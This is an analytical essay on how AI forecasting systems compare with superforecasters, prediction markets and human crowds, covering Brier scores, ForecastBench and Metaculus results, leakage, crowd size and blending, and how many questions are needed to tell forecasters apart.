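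Forecasting start-ups also cite their trading profits as evidence. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Hindustan Times ranks this as the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Another founder told Alexander that his company was beating the stock market by 25%.

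These claims come from people who sell forecasts, and we hear about them because they are so large. Turning $35 into $1.9 million takes almost 16 doublings. Someone who bet everything on a fair coin 16 times in a row would win every time in about one of 65,000 attempts, so if a million people tried it, about 15 would succeed. Summer probably didn't bet this way, and luck would be a poor explanation for a profit built up over thousands of small bets. But we can't tell from the total how many bets there were or how large each one was.

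Even if the profit came entirely from skill, it would only show that the AI was better than the traders it bet against. Alexander points out that the best human forecasters probably beat the markets too. When he asked the Kalshi trader whether he could repeat the profit, the trader said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money. That sounds more like finding badly priced markets than forecasting better than an elite group.

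There may also be a limit to how far ahead anyone can get. Alexander quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance and that people are already close to the limit. If they are right, p(1 − p) would account for nearly all of a good forecaster's Brier score, and (f − p)² would already be small.

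If an AI system's lead over elite forecasters is small, it would also be hard to detect. Suppose superforecasters are typically ten percentage points away from the best available probability. A perfect forecaster with the same information would then beat them by only 0.01, which is less than the uncertainty of 0.017 in their ForecastBench score on market questions. The benchmark could therefore fail to distinguish a perfect system from superforecasters.

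Superforecasters would need to forecast about 170 resolved market questions, three times the current number, for a gap of 0.01 to be twice the standard error of their score, assuming scores vary as much as they have so far. If their forecasts are typically only five percentage points from the best probability, the gap would be 0.0025 and they would need about 2,700 questions.

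## The case that the lead is in breadth and speed, not judgment

An AI system could match the best human forecasters overall and still be worse than them at part of the job. Robert de Neufville, who works with the start-up Preseen, argues something like this in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, his August 2026 essay for Telling the Future. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, but he still says that AI's judgment "is generally worse than ours", because people learn from living in the world how things tend to go.

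De Neufville now thinks forecasting needs less judgment than he used to. People often fall back on judgment because a proper analysis would take too long. A model can do the analysis instead, and he says it gets through as much in half an hour as he could in a week. Preseen's agent has done research that few people would do for one question among fifty. For one Metaculus Cup question, it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, in PDFs from the country's election board. For another, about the Pope's travel schedule, it monitored Vatican newsletters.

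These are good examples of thorough research, but they don't show how much the research improved the forecasts, and de Neufville doesn't measure the judgment of either agents or people. One of the flaws he lists in current agents is a failure of research, since they can't open some web pages that people can. Others look more like failures of judgment, such as sometimes misapplying probability, trusting their own reasoning too much or missing connections, though he adds that people do all of these too.

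### Four ways to be ahead

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting agent as a loop. The agent starts with a question and whatever information is available before the forecast. It searches, reads or runs a calculation, adds the result to its information, and repeats. When it stops, a final step turns everything it has gathered into a probability.

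Judgment in the narrow sense is how well a forecaster weighs evidence once it has gathered it. A model can be ahead of a crowd without being better at this. It may have read more, it may update sooner, or it may answer questions that no crowd has considered. The distinction isn't exact, since deciding what to search for also takes judgment.

Reading more can make up for poor judgment. Suppose everything a crowd has read supports a probability of 50%, and a document that nobody in the crowd can read would move it to either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. A crowd with perfect judgment answers 50% and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A model that reads the document but adjusts too little, answering 70% or 30%, has an expected score of 0.17. Of that, 0.16 comes from the uncertainty that remains after reading the document, and only 0.01 comes from the model adjusting too little.

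There is some evidence that reading widely helps bots. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average and the others used 1.0. But developers who add a second source may also be more careful in other ways. The spring 2026 tournament allows a cleaner comparison, because Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. The bot that used the news service AskNews scored better than the one that did no research, but their confidence intervals overlapped. That is surprisingly weak support for research, although DeepSeek-R1 was an old model by then and a newer one might have made better use of what it found.

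Some of the difference in reading comes from access. Hindustan Times reports that Mantic, another forecasting start-up, gives its AI access to paywalled specialist datasets. A well-funded crowd could buy the same data. The newspaper also expects that people will still be able to collect information in the real world, so they would keep some research advantage of their own.

Updating sooner helps whenever the news changes. Suppose an event moves the best available probability by 30 points during a ten-week question, and a crowd takes a week to catch up. Even if the crowd is exactly right before and after that week, the delay adds 0.009 to its average Brier score.

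This advantage counts in the Metaculus Cup, which scores forecasts the whole time a question is open, but not in the matches between Pros and bots, which compare forecasts only when a question closes. AI systems won the Cup but were only about level with the Pros in the matches. This is weak evidence that part of their Cup lead came from updating, since the Cup's entrants may have been weaker than the Pros.

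Models also reach a first forecast quickly. The bots in the Metaculus matches had far less time than the Pros. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that on ForecastBench, the human participants had seven days, while the teams running language models received the questions 24 hours before the deadline.

This speed makes it practical to ask questions that no crowd has answered. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system had read 16 websites after two minutes and gave a probability of 7% after five. In a later post, he points out that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. Someone who wanted to know how ten yes-or-no conditions jointly affect an outcome would need forecasts for 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask of people but affordable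 to get from a model. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says the most advanced systems also write their own questions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

However, a model can cover more questions than a crowd without forecasting them accurately. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. And where no crowd has made a forecast, there is no crowd label, so the model has no supervisor rather than a weak one.

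The remaining possible advantage, weighing the same evidence better, is the hardest to observe. Statisticians can split the accuracy of forecasts into bias, noise and information. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) does this for several versions of one model, each trained with a different reward, and finds that the version rewarded with the Brier score gained the most information. But "information" is a statistical measure of how closely forecasts follow outcomes. It can rise because a forecaster read more or because it understood more of what it read, so this method can't separate research from judgment.

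### How small a crowd has to be

A crowd can also be weak simply because it has too few people. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose each person's forecast typically misses the best available probability by 15 percentage points, a standard deviation of 0.15. The crowd has no shared bias, so the misses in each direction cancel out over many questions. But any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because they read some of the same news. The average of k people's forecasts then has a mean squared error of

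0.0225 × (0.2 + 0.8/k)

One person's squared error is 0.15², or 0.0225. Averaging people's forecasts divides the independent 80% of that error by the number of people but leaves the shared 20% unchanged.

| People in the crowd | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.0105 |
| 7 | 0.0071 |
| 8 | 0.0068 |
| 20 | 0.0054 |
| 100 | 0.0047 |
| No limit | 0.0045 |

A model with an error of 0.007 beats crowds of up to seven people and loses to larger ones. If three people produced each of a developer's labels, the model would be stronger than the crowd supervising it. The developer could reverse that by recruiting five more people per question, even if nobody's judgment improved.

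The assumption of no shared bias matters a great deal because, as *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) explains, averaging does not necessarily remove one. If everyone in the crowd forecast five points too high, that would add 0.0025 to every row of the table. An unlimited crowd would then have an error of 0.007, the same as the model's, so no real crowd, however large, could beat the model.

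The crowd's bias helps the model only if the model doesn't share it. If the model were also five points too high, its error would rise by the same 0.0025 and it would again beat crowds of up to seven. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the biases of language models and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT, and suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data. But the correlation is across only five categories of question, so it falls just short of the usual two-sided threshold for statistical significance.

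The formula may also underestimate crowds, because it treats every difference between people as error. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* argues that disagreement often comes more from people knowing different things than from noise in their forecasts. If so, moving the average forecast further from 50% can recover some of their combined knowledge, and how far to move it depends on how much their information overlaps. A small crowd whose members have different sources could then beat a model that it loses to in the table.

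### Giving the crowd the model's research

To test whether the model's lead comes from research or judgment, researchers would have to give a crowd the same deadline as the model and the documents it gathered on each question. If the crowd caught up, the model's lead came from research. If the model stayed ahead, it was weighing the evidence better. If the crowd overtook it, de Neufville would be right that people have better judgment.

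The file would have to contain the documents themselves and not the model's summary, because the summary reflects the model's opinion about what matters. It should also leave out the model's probability, or people could copy it. Nobody can read a hundred documents by the half-hour deadline the crowd shares with the model, so a second crowd could have the same file for a week. If the second crowd caught up with the model and the first did not, the model's advantage would be speed.

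Such a test would need roughly 4,400 questions for the gap of 0.0035 to reach twice its standard error. This assumes that the model is competing against the crowd of three in the table, that their errors are independent, and that each event has a 25% chance of happening.

There doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind with superforecasters or Pros. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) comes closest. It used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. 346 managers made the same kind of comparison with the same information, and three investors with business degrees ranked all the projects without using any technology.

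The models did much better than the human evaluators. The best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.74 with the real one and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The evaluators' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and combining their answers didn't beat the best model. This is evidence against the view that models win only by reading more, because here they had nothing extra to read.

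With 30 projects, the correlation of 0.74 has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.5 to 0.87, and the best of many models probably had some luck. Ranking projects doesn't test whether a forecaster can choose good probabilities. The managers were also not selected for forecasting skill. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that the models could draw on millions of similar cases from their training. It seems fair to count this as judgment, though you could call it information instead, because people usually say an investor has good judgment if they have seen hundreds of pitches and can tell which ones will fail.

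Giving people access to a model is a looser version of the test, because they see its opinions as well as its evidence. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, did this in a small pilot study with students and other adults in Berkeley, using live Polymarket questions. People without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147 and the models alone scored 0.055. Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups afterwards, according to how they had worked:

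| How people used the model | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Went back and forth with it, adding their own reasoning | 9 | 0.038 |

The last group was close to the market's score of 0.035. The other 33 people were in groups that did worse than the models alone, so the model's help was not enough for most participants. If that holds more widely, giving a crowd a research file might not close the gap either. But two of the groups had only nine people, and oddly, people who mostly adopted a model's answer scored nearly twice as badly as the models did.

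The older experiment with 991 people and a GPT-4 Turbo assistant reveals little about research, because the assistant had no internet access. It could give advice but couldn't provide recent evidence. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked the participants to forecast six quantities, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Some participants had an assistant told to act as a superforecaster, while the control group had a weaker model that refused to forecast.

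A third group had an assistant instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, the usual frequencies of similar events. When the researchers asked it directly for the number of refugees and migrants, its answer was 471% too high. Yet its users' errors were 28% smaller than the control group's, while those of the good assistant's users were 24% smaller. The good assistant helped more only when Schoenegger and colleagues dropped an unusual question about Bitcoin. Accurate information from the assistant therefore can't explain the whole benefit. Perhaps people thought harder when they had something to argue with.

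*Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, another early experiment, ran the test in reverse by showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast and letting them revise their own. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate. The models didn't make the best use of the crowd's forecast, which is a failure of judgment, though both models are now very old.

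Researchers can also keep the judgment the same by using one model and varying only how much it reads. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed research, registered events for it, and forecast those events. The same model also made forecasts after reading only a source paper and the short registrations. The agents' extra reading and searching made no measurable difference. The Brier scores differed by 0.006, with an interval that included zero. The average forecast of six models that had read only the paper and registrations scored 0.179, better than the agents' 0.192. For these questions at least, combining several models' forecasts improved accuracy more than further research did.

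The best available evidence on elite forecasters is still the contest between the bots and the Pros, which was nearly level. The Pros had AI tools and extra time, which gave them at least some of the models' advantage in reading. A near-level result under those conditions makes a large gap in judgment less likely in either direction, but it doesn't rule out that the Pros had better judgment and the bots roughly made up for it with better research.

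### Whether the distinction matters for a label

A developer training a model on crowd labels might not care whether the errors in them came from too little time or poor judgment. Suppose the crowd says 50% because nobody read a relevant document in Amharic, but would have said 80% with another week. The label is still 50%, and if the model has read the document, training on that label teaches it to disregard the document. On this objection, the crowd is the weaker supervisor even if it could have matched the model with more time, because the label it gave is worse than the model's forecast.

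That is right for labels that already exist. The distinction matters when a developer is deciding how to get new ones, because spending more on the crowd can close a research gap. The developer could pay people to work longer, buy them the paywalled data or recruit more of them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that the benchmark's superforecasters had too many questions and too little time. If so, the human score on ForecastBench partly reflects the study's budget.

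Cost is a serious obstacle to using superforecasters to label training data. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At those prices, a thousand forecasts would cost about $10 million from superforecasters and a few thousand dollars from FutureSearch. A developer might pay for human labels on a handful of important questions, but probably not on a whole training set.

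Giving the crowd the model's research would be much cheaper, but people who all read the same file might make the same mistakes. Suppose this reduced the typical individual error in the earlier example from 0.15 to 0.12 but raised the correlation between errors from 0.2 to 0.4. The expected squared error would fall from 0.0105 to 0.0086 for a crowd of three, but rise from 0.0047 to 0.0058 for a crowd of 100. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this kind of loss in crowd accuracy among their 991 participants and didn't find consistent evidence of it.

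Spending can't close a judgment gap in the same way. In the example, if the model's error were 0.004, no number of extra people would be enough, because even an unlimited crowd has an error of 0.0045. The developer could hire more skilled people instead, but once the best forecasters have the evidence and enough time to use it, more spending won't help. Developers can still keep working on the model. Hindustan Times notes that they can wipe a bot's memory and have it forecast the same past event again with different instructions, as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person.

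## Which crowd, with what information, at what moment

Much of the disagreement over whether AI systems have caught up with human forecasters comes from researchers making different comparisons. *AIA Forecaster*, a paper from the investment firm Bridgewater, illustrates this with a single system. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.075 (lower is better), compared with 0.074 for the superforecasters' median, 0.096 for the market price and 0.104 for the general public's median. The researchers then collected harder questions, from markets where people had traded at least 5,000 contracts, and on these the market price did better than the system, scoring 0.111 to its 0.126.

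Before calling a crowd the weaker supervisor, a developer needs to know who was in it, what information the crowd and the model could each read, and when each made its forecasts. The main comparisons between models and crowds differ on all three.

| Comparison | Human forecast | Did the AI see a crowd forecast? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus matches | Median of ten Pros | No | Same questions, but the Pros had longer |
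| ForecastBench | Median of about eight superforecasters per question | Yes, on market questions | People in July 2024, current systems later |
| *AIA Forecaster*, live test | Market price | No | Same week in August 2025 |
| Douven | Play-money market price | No | Price at closing, or at the model's training cutoff |

### One forecast or a median

The superforecasters' median has an advantage over a single answer from a model, and Bridgewater's researchers measured how much a model gains from combining its answers too. They had a model research each of the 498 original ForecastBench questions ten times, then improved the result in stages:

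| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run of the model | 0.1182 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| A supervising model searches for facts to settle disagreements between the runs | 0.1125 |
| A formula pushes the result away from 50% | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median, for comparison | 0.1110 |

A single run of the model is clearly behind the superforecasters, but the finished system is slightly ahead. The system's last step puts it ahead, and the superforecasters' median in the table doesn't include that step. When the researchers also applied the step to the human forecasts, their system stayed ahead even with the setting that suited the superforecasters best. The lead in the table is only 0.0034, with a p-value of 0.15, so it could easily be luck.

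The method of combining human forecasts also matters, especially for an unselected crowd. The public's median scored 0.145 on these questions and its mean scored 0.159, a difference four times the system's lead over the superforecasters. Switching from the median to the mean worsened the superforecasters' score by only 0.0013, probably because they made fewer wild guesses.

If a developer plans to run the model only once per question, the score of a ten-run system provides little evidence about whether the crowd is weaker than the model.

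### Crowd forecasts go stale

The market price that ForecastBench includes in a question is usually ten days older than the deadline for answering it. Dominus found that, on 3,175 resolved questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the price on the deadline had a score of 0.0767. Ten days of news therefore improved the score by 0.0076, more than twice the Bridgewater system's lead over superforecasters.

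If nobody can predict which way a price will move, that improvement equals the average squared change in the price, which puts the typical change over the ten days at about nine percentage points. A program with no forecasting ability would beat the older crowd forecast by 0.0076 just by copying the newer price.

The same problem affects any comparison between a one-time poll and a price that keeps updating. On the 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' July 2024 forecasts scored 0.083, and market prices on the day those forecasts were due scored 0.100. Closing prices, which include months of extra news, would make the superforecasters look much worse. A model that reads today's news may likewise beat a crowd label from last year, even if the crowd would forecast better than the model today. The developer could check this by asking the crowd to forecast again.

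In a backtest, the risk is instead that the model has access to news from after the crowd's forecast. Xu and colleagues distinguish feature leakage, where the model's inputs contain later information, from parametric leakage, where its training data already includes the outcomes.

Bridgewater's researchers found cases of feature leakage. When they asked a search service about shares in Tapestry, a fashion company, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024, it returned a price from July 2025. OpenAI's OSS-120b seemed to beat the liquid markets, scoring 0.108 against their 0.111 (lower is better), but the researchers dismissed the result because 17% of the model's news searches had revealed information from after the cutoff, affecting 57% of the questions.

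They estimate that about 1.65% of their own system's search results leaked. Giving the system no credit on the most suspicious questions worsened its ForecastBench score by 0.0007. That change is small compared with large gaps in score, but it is a fifth of the lead over superforecasters. The real effect could be larger, because the model that checked for leaks missed 9 of the 25 that people found in a sample.

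### The copier line

On ForecastBench's market questions, a system can score well by repeating the market price it is given, as GPT-4.5 largely did. Bastani and colleagues report that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calls the score a program would get by only repeating the price the "copier line." On the Forecasting Research Institute's 100-point index in August 2026, the copier line was 70.9, the superforecasters scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The superforecasters were therefore about five points above the line, and Cassi's system was about six above it.

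ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. The typical run scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The models would have scored higher still by copying the price exactly.

Search makes a difference here. Bridgewater's researchers tested a model with and without search on their 76 market questions, and blocked the main prediction market sites so it couldn't look up prices itself.

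| What the forecaster had | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search, no price | 0.116 |
| Price, no search | 0.103 |
| The price itself | 0.096 |
| Search, no price | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |

A model that reads the news can therefore contribute more than a copy of the price, at least on these questions.

Dominus also tested whether each of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, all with at least 50 resolved market questions, had beaten the market. It calculated the average difference between each forecaster's squared errors and the market's, then resampled the forecaster's questions 2,000 times to see how much that average might vary. To allow for luck across so many tests, it used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

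After this correction, 442 forecasters were worse than the market and none were demonstrably better. Without it, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) looked better. Luck alone could explain two such results, since 90 forecasters were not significantly worse than the market on the uncorrected test, and about two of them would appear better even if none had a real advantage.

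Dominus describes the 442 as doing worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the price on the deadline. A forecaster that exactly copied the price shown would be 0.0076 behind the deadline price on average, and over thousands of questions it could end up among the 442. The choice of price matters on the smaller published leaderboard, where 239 of 273 entries score no better than the deadline price, but only 204 score no better than the price in the question.

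The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published a reply to the analysis, but it told Dominus that it uses the deadline price because systems on this leaderboard may use tools and so can look up the latest price. That is a fair standard for a system with search but too strict for a model that only gets the question text.

Using the older price would also make the best forecasters look better. If the average difference between the prices applies to their questions, the superforecasters' lead over the market would grow from 0.017 to about 0.025, and Cassi's from 0.022 to about 0.030. Both results would be stronger evidence of skill, but they probably wouldn't remain statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests.

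Under that correction, Cassi's p-value of 0.004 would count as a discovery only if at least 43 forecasters looked better than the market. If only one did, it would need a p-value below 0.0001. The smallest possible value with 2,000 samples is 0.0005, so a single forecaster could not have passed, however good it was. "None demonstrably beat the price" is true, but it partly reflects the hundreds of weaker systems in the same test.

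This correction matters less for the superforecasters than for Cassi. The benchmark included them from the start as its human standard, so nobody picked them out for scoring well. Their p-value of 0.017 is reasonable evidence that they improved on the market price, although it comes from only 57 questions.

It is harder to tell which of the leading systems are copying. One anonymous system near the top gave forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price 67% of the time. But about half of all market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where two independent forecasters would often give nearly the same answer, so Dominus says that resembling the price doesn't prove a system copied it. Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had explored whether the top systems were forecasting independently, and the copier line doesn't settle that question.

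Stewart wrote in *Ben Stewart's quick takes* that it would be "massively disappointing" if access to human forecasts explained much of the models' performance. That reaction makes sense if the goal is to forecast questions no crowd has answered. ForecastBench has a separate leaderboard for models that don't see the market price, but the Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus it plans to retire that leaderboard. Retiring it would remove useful evidence about what models can do without a crowd.

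### Two meanings of "stronger"

A model can be stronger than a crowd by having lower expected error. A stricter standard is that someone who has the model's forecast gains nothing from also seeing the crowd's. A model can easily meet the first standard without meeting the second.

The way to test for redundancy is to blend the two forecasts and see whether the best blend still gives the crowd any weight. If the crowd has weight w and the model has weight 1 − w, then

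Brier(blend) = w × Brier(crowd) + (1 − w) × Brier(model) − w(1 − w) × D

where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The last term is the benefit of disagreement. Whenever the forecasts differ, the blend scores better than the weighted average of their separate scores. The weight on the crowd that gives the best score is

w = 1/2 − [Brier(crowd) − Brier(model)] / 2D

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The crowd is therefore redundant in a blend only if its Brier score is worse than the model's by at least D.

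Suppose the model and the crowd typically differ by ten percentage points, so D is 0.01. If the model is ahead by 0.003, the best blend still gives the crowd 35% of the weight and beats the model alone by about 0.0012. The crowd's weight falls to zero once the model's lead reaches 0.01.

*AIA Forecaster* reports this test for the liquid markets, where the market price was more accurate than the AI system. The best blend gave the market 67% of the weight and the AI 33% (95% interval 12% to 47%). The blend scored 0.106, better than the market's 0.111 and the AI's 0.126. By the formula above, these scores imply that the AI and the market typically disagreed by about 21 points, which was enough for the blend to improve on both.

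A less accurate forecaster can help because it makes different mistakes. If the best available probability is 60%, the market's forecast is 70% and the AI's is 45%, the AI is further off, but in the other direction. A blend with two thirds of the weight on the market gives about 62%.

That result shows that a weaker AI adds something to a market. The 76 ForecastBench market questions test whether a weaker crowd adds something to an AI, because the AI was ahead on them. The best blend of the two gave the market only 14% of the weight. On questions left out of the fitting, such blends scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI system's 0.075. *AIA Forecaster* concludes that the market price added nothing.

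This conclusion is probably wrong, because the AI system's prompt seems to have already included the market price. Its score of 0.075 is the one the researchers report for the version with the price in the prompt. If so, blending the price in again would add little. Without the price, the system scored 0.085, better than the market's 0.096, so the AI was stronger in the first sense. But adding the price to the prompt improved its score by 0.010, so the crowd wasn't redundant.

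These results are uncertain because the test used only 76 questions. The 95% interval for the market's weight runs from 0 to 58%, so even taken at face value, the test couldn't show that the crowd was redundant.

A proper test would hide the crowd's forecast from the model, take both forecasts on the same day, choose the weights for combining them on one set of questions, and score the combination on another. A simple weighted combination may be enough. When Douven combined 15 language models, a logistic regression, which gives each model a weight, did about as well as a neural network.

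*Two Heads Are Better Than One* learned its weights on separate questions in this way. In 11 of 16 comparison groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so the best pair's result in each was probably partly luck.

Crowds may become redundant faster as models improve. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* cites evidence that more accurate language models also agree more with human crowds. D would then shrink as the models got better, and a smaller lead would reduce the crowd's weight to zero. Some convergence is inevitable, because two forecasters who both approach the best available probability also approach each other.

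### How many questions it takes to tell

Even a fair comparison can fail to identify the better forecaster if it has too few questions. The number required is roughly

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

where d is the true difference in Brier score and s is the standard deviation of the difference from question to question. The 2.8 comes from adding 1.96, for a test at the 5% significance level, to 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The formula assumes that both forecasters answer the same independent questions. If d is 0.01 and s is 0.1, then n is 784.

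The spring 2026 match between the Pros and the bots had 99 questions. If Metaculus used Brier scores with the same variation, a match of that size would detect a true difference of 0.01 only about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the difference would have to be at least 0.028, which is more than the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench in 2025. Getting the 784 questions needed for the same chance of detecting a 0.01 difference would take about eight such seasons, and the models would have changed long before the end.

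With just enough questions to make a gap twice its standard error, a test would detect a gap of that size only about half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes almost twice as many questions. For the 1.25-point gap between the Pros and the bots in spring 2026, that means about 1,700 questions instead of about 850.

The value of s also depends on which forecasters the system is compared with. The p-values in *AIA Forecaster* imply that s was between about 0.05 and 0.1 when its system was compared with superforecasters on ForecastBench. It was between 0.3 and 0.4 when the system was compared with prices in liquid markets, because the system and the market disagreed much more. With s at 0.35, detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 9,600 questions.

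The researchers had 1,610 questions about liquid markets, but these came from only 322 markets, each used on five dates. If a market resolves unexpectedly, all five forecasts score worse, so the set provides less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. Their live test had the advantage that nobody knew the answers yet. The AI system scored 0.100 without seeing prices and the market scored 0.111, but only 64 markets had closed, which the researchers say is too few to tell the two apart.

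A difference of 0.01 can matter because in some fields even large improvements in knowledge have small effects on the average score. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives an example from sports. A model given the home team and both teams' win-loss records did only 0.8 percentage points better than one given only the home team. Prediction markets did another 0.4 points better.

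### Performance gap recovered near zero

These uncertainties are especially damaging for PGR, which near parity divides one small difference by another. Suppose the crowd scores 0.111 and the ceiling is 0.108. These are the rounded scores of the superforecasters and the Bridgewater system, which here stands in for a model trained on outcome labels. A student trained on the crowd's forecasts scores 0.110. Its PGR is

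(0.111 − 0.110) / (0.111 − 0.108) = 1/3

The student recovered a third of the gap, but this is not very informative because the whole gap is only 0.003. With 498 questions and s at 0.1, the standard error of a difference between two forecasters is about 0.0045, which is larger than the gap. The reported p-value implies a smaller standard error, between 0.0024 and 0.0033, but even then the 95% margin of error is at least 0.0047 in either direction.

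The true ceiling could therefore be well above or below 0.108. Keeping the crowd at 0.111 and the student at 0.110, PGR would change like this:

| Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|
| 0.103 | 13% |
| 0.108 | 33% |
| 0.1105 | 200% |
| 0.112 | −100% |

In every row, the student is better than the crowd by the same 0.001. PGR is negative in the last row because the supposed ceiling is worse than the crowd, which means the model was never the stronger forecaster. The student's score is also uncertain, so the real range of PGR is wider than the table shows.

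Near parity, it is better to report the difference between the student and the crowd, with its confidence interval. PGR is useful only when the gap is much larger than the uncertainty. With 498 questions and s = 0.1, the gap would have to be about 0.045 for the standard error of PGR to fall to around ten percentage points. The gap between the general public and the superforecasters on the same ForecastBench questions was only 0.034.

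## Which kinds of question favour the model

A model and a crowd that are equally accurate on average may perform very differently on particular kinds of question. If so, a developer could use crowd labels only where the crowd still forecasts better. The evidence for doing this is limited, because dividing a benchmark by question type leaves few questions in each type. Almost all of it also comes from questions that resolved within months, rather than long-range or conditional ones.

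### Dataset questions and market questions

AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. Until shortly before then, only one system, from Google DeepMind, had ranked above them. The preliminary leaderboard covers only dataset questions and lists a system once at least 225 of them have resolved, usually about ten days after the system enters.

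The 17 results are not independent, because three of the submissions came from one company, Torchcast, and FRI compared all 17 with the same human score from 2024. If the superforecasters were unlucky on their dataset questions, every system looks better than it is. Early rankings have also reversed before. Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, and three had dropped back below them by mid-April. But it is less likely that all 17 will drop back, and FRI's own analysis suggests that the early rankings are fairly stable.

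FRI and Good Judgment largely agree on why these questions suit machines. There is usually a long record of past values, such as stock prices or temperatures. FRI says language models are especially well suited to looking up lots of data and working out base rates. Good Judgment also mentions base rates and adds that feedback comes quickly. It thinks poor results from models would be more newsworthy than good ones. People can work out base rates too, given enough time.

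Good Judgment also thinks the comparison has become less fair. The superforecasters first saw the question templates in 2024, whereas developers now know both the templates and the data sources. A developer could turn years of past data into thousands of practice questions. FRI plans to update the dataset questions in autumn 2026, which may show how much of the AI lead depends on this familiarity.

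A developer has little need for crowd labels on these questions, because many resolve within weeks and outcome labels then cost almost nothing to collect.

FRI says market questions are harder for models because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events. In April 2026 the superforecasters had an index of 80.3 on these questions, and the best AI system had 75.8. Good Judgment converts these to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 and says the AI's error was about 50% larger. That percentage depends on the average question difficulty included in the index. On August's harder questions, the same difference of 0.020 would have made the AI's error only about a third larger. The superforecasters' lead of 0.020 is still substantial, and slightly larger than the 0.017 margin of error around their score.

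By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and Dominus put its lead at about 0.005 in August. The best AI score had therefore improved by roughly 0.025 in four months. At the rate Bastani and colleagues estimated in 2025, that improvement would have taken a year and a half, so luck probably explains some of it.

Good Judgment replied that some market questions are really dataset questions. FRI's own examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases contain most of what a forecaster needs to answer them. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the superforecasters' lead in April, which Good Judgment had called striking. FRI could settle this by scoring one-off events separately from questions with a long statistical record.

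### Answer formats

ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions. The Metaculus matches between Pros and bots also include multiple-choice questions and numeric ones, where forecasters spread their probability over a range of possible values. Metaculus gives the bot team's average head-to-head score for each format:

| Format | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
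| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 |

The bots gained about 27 points on numeric questions in a year and ended up ahead. One plausible reason is that many numeric questions resemble dataset questions. Someone forecasting Tesla's quarterly deliveries can start from past deliveries and calculate how much they usually vary. Some developers also write code for numeric questions. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, builds a full probability distribution for each one, though Metaculus doesn't claim that this is why it won.

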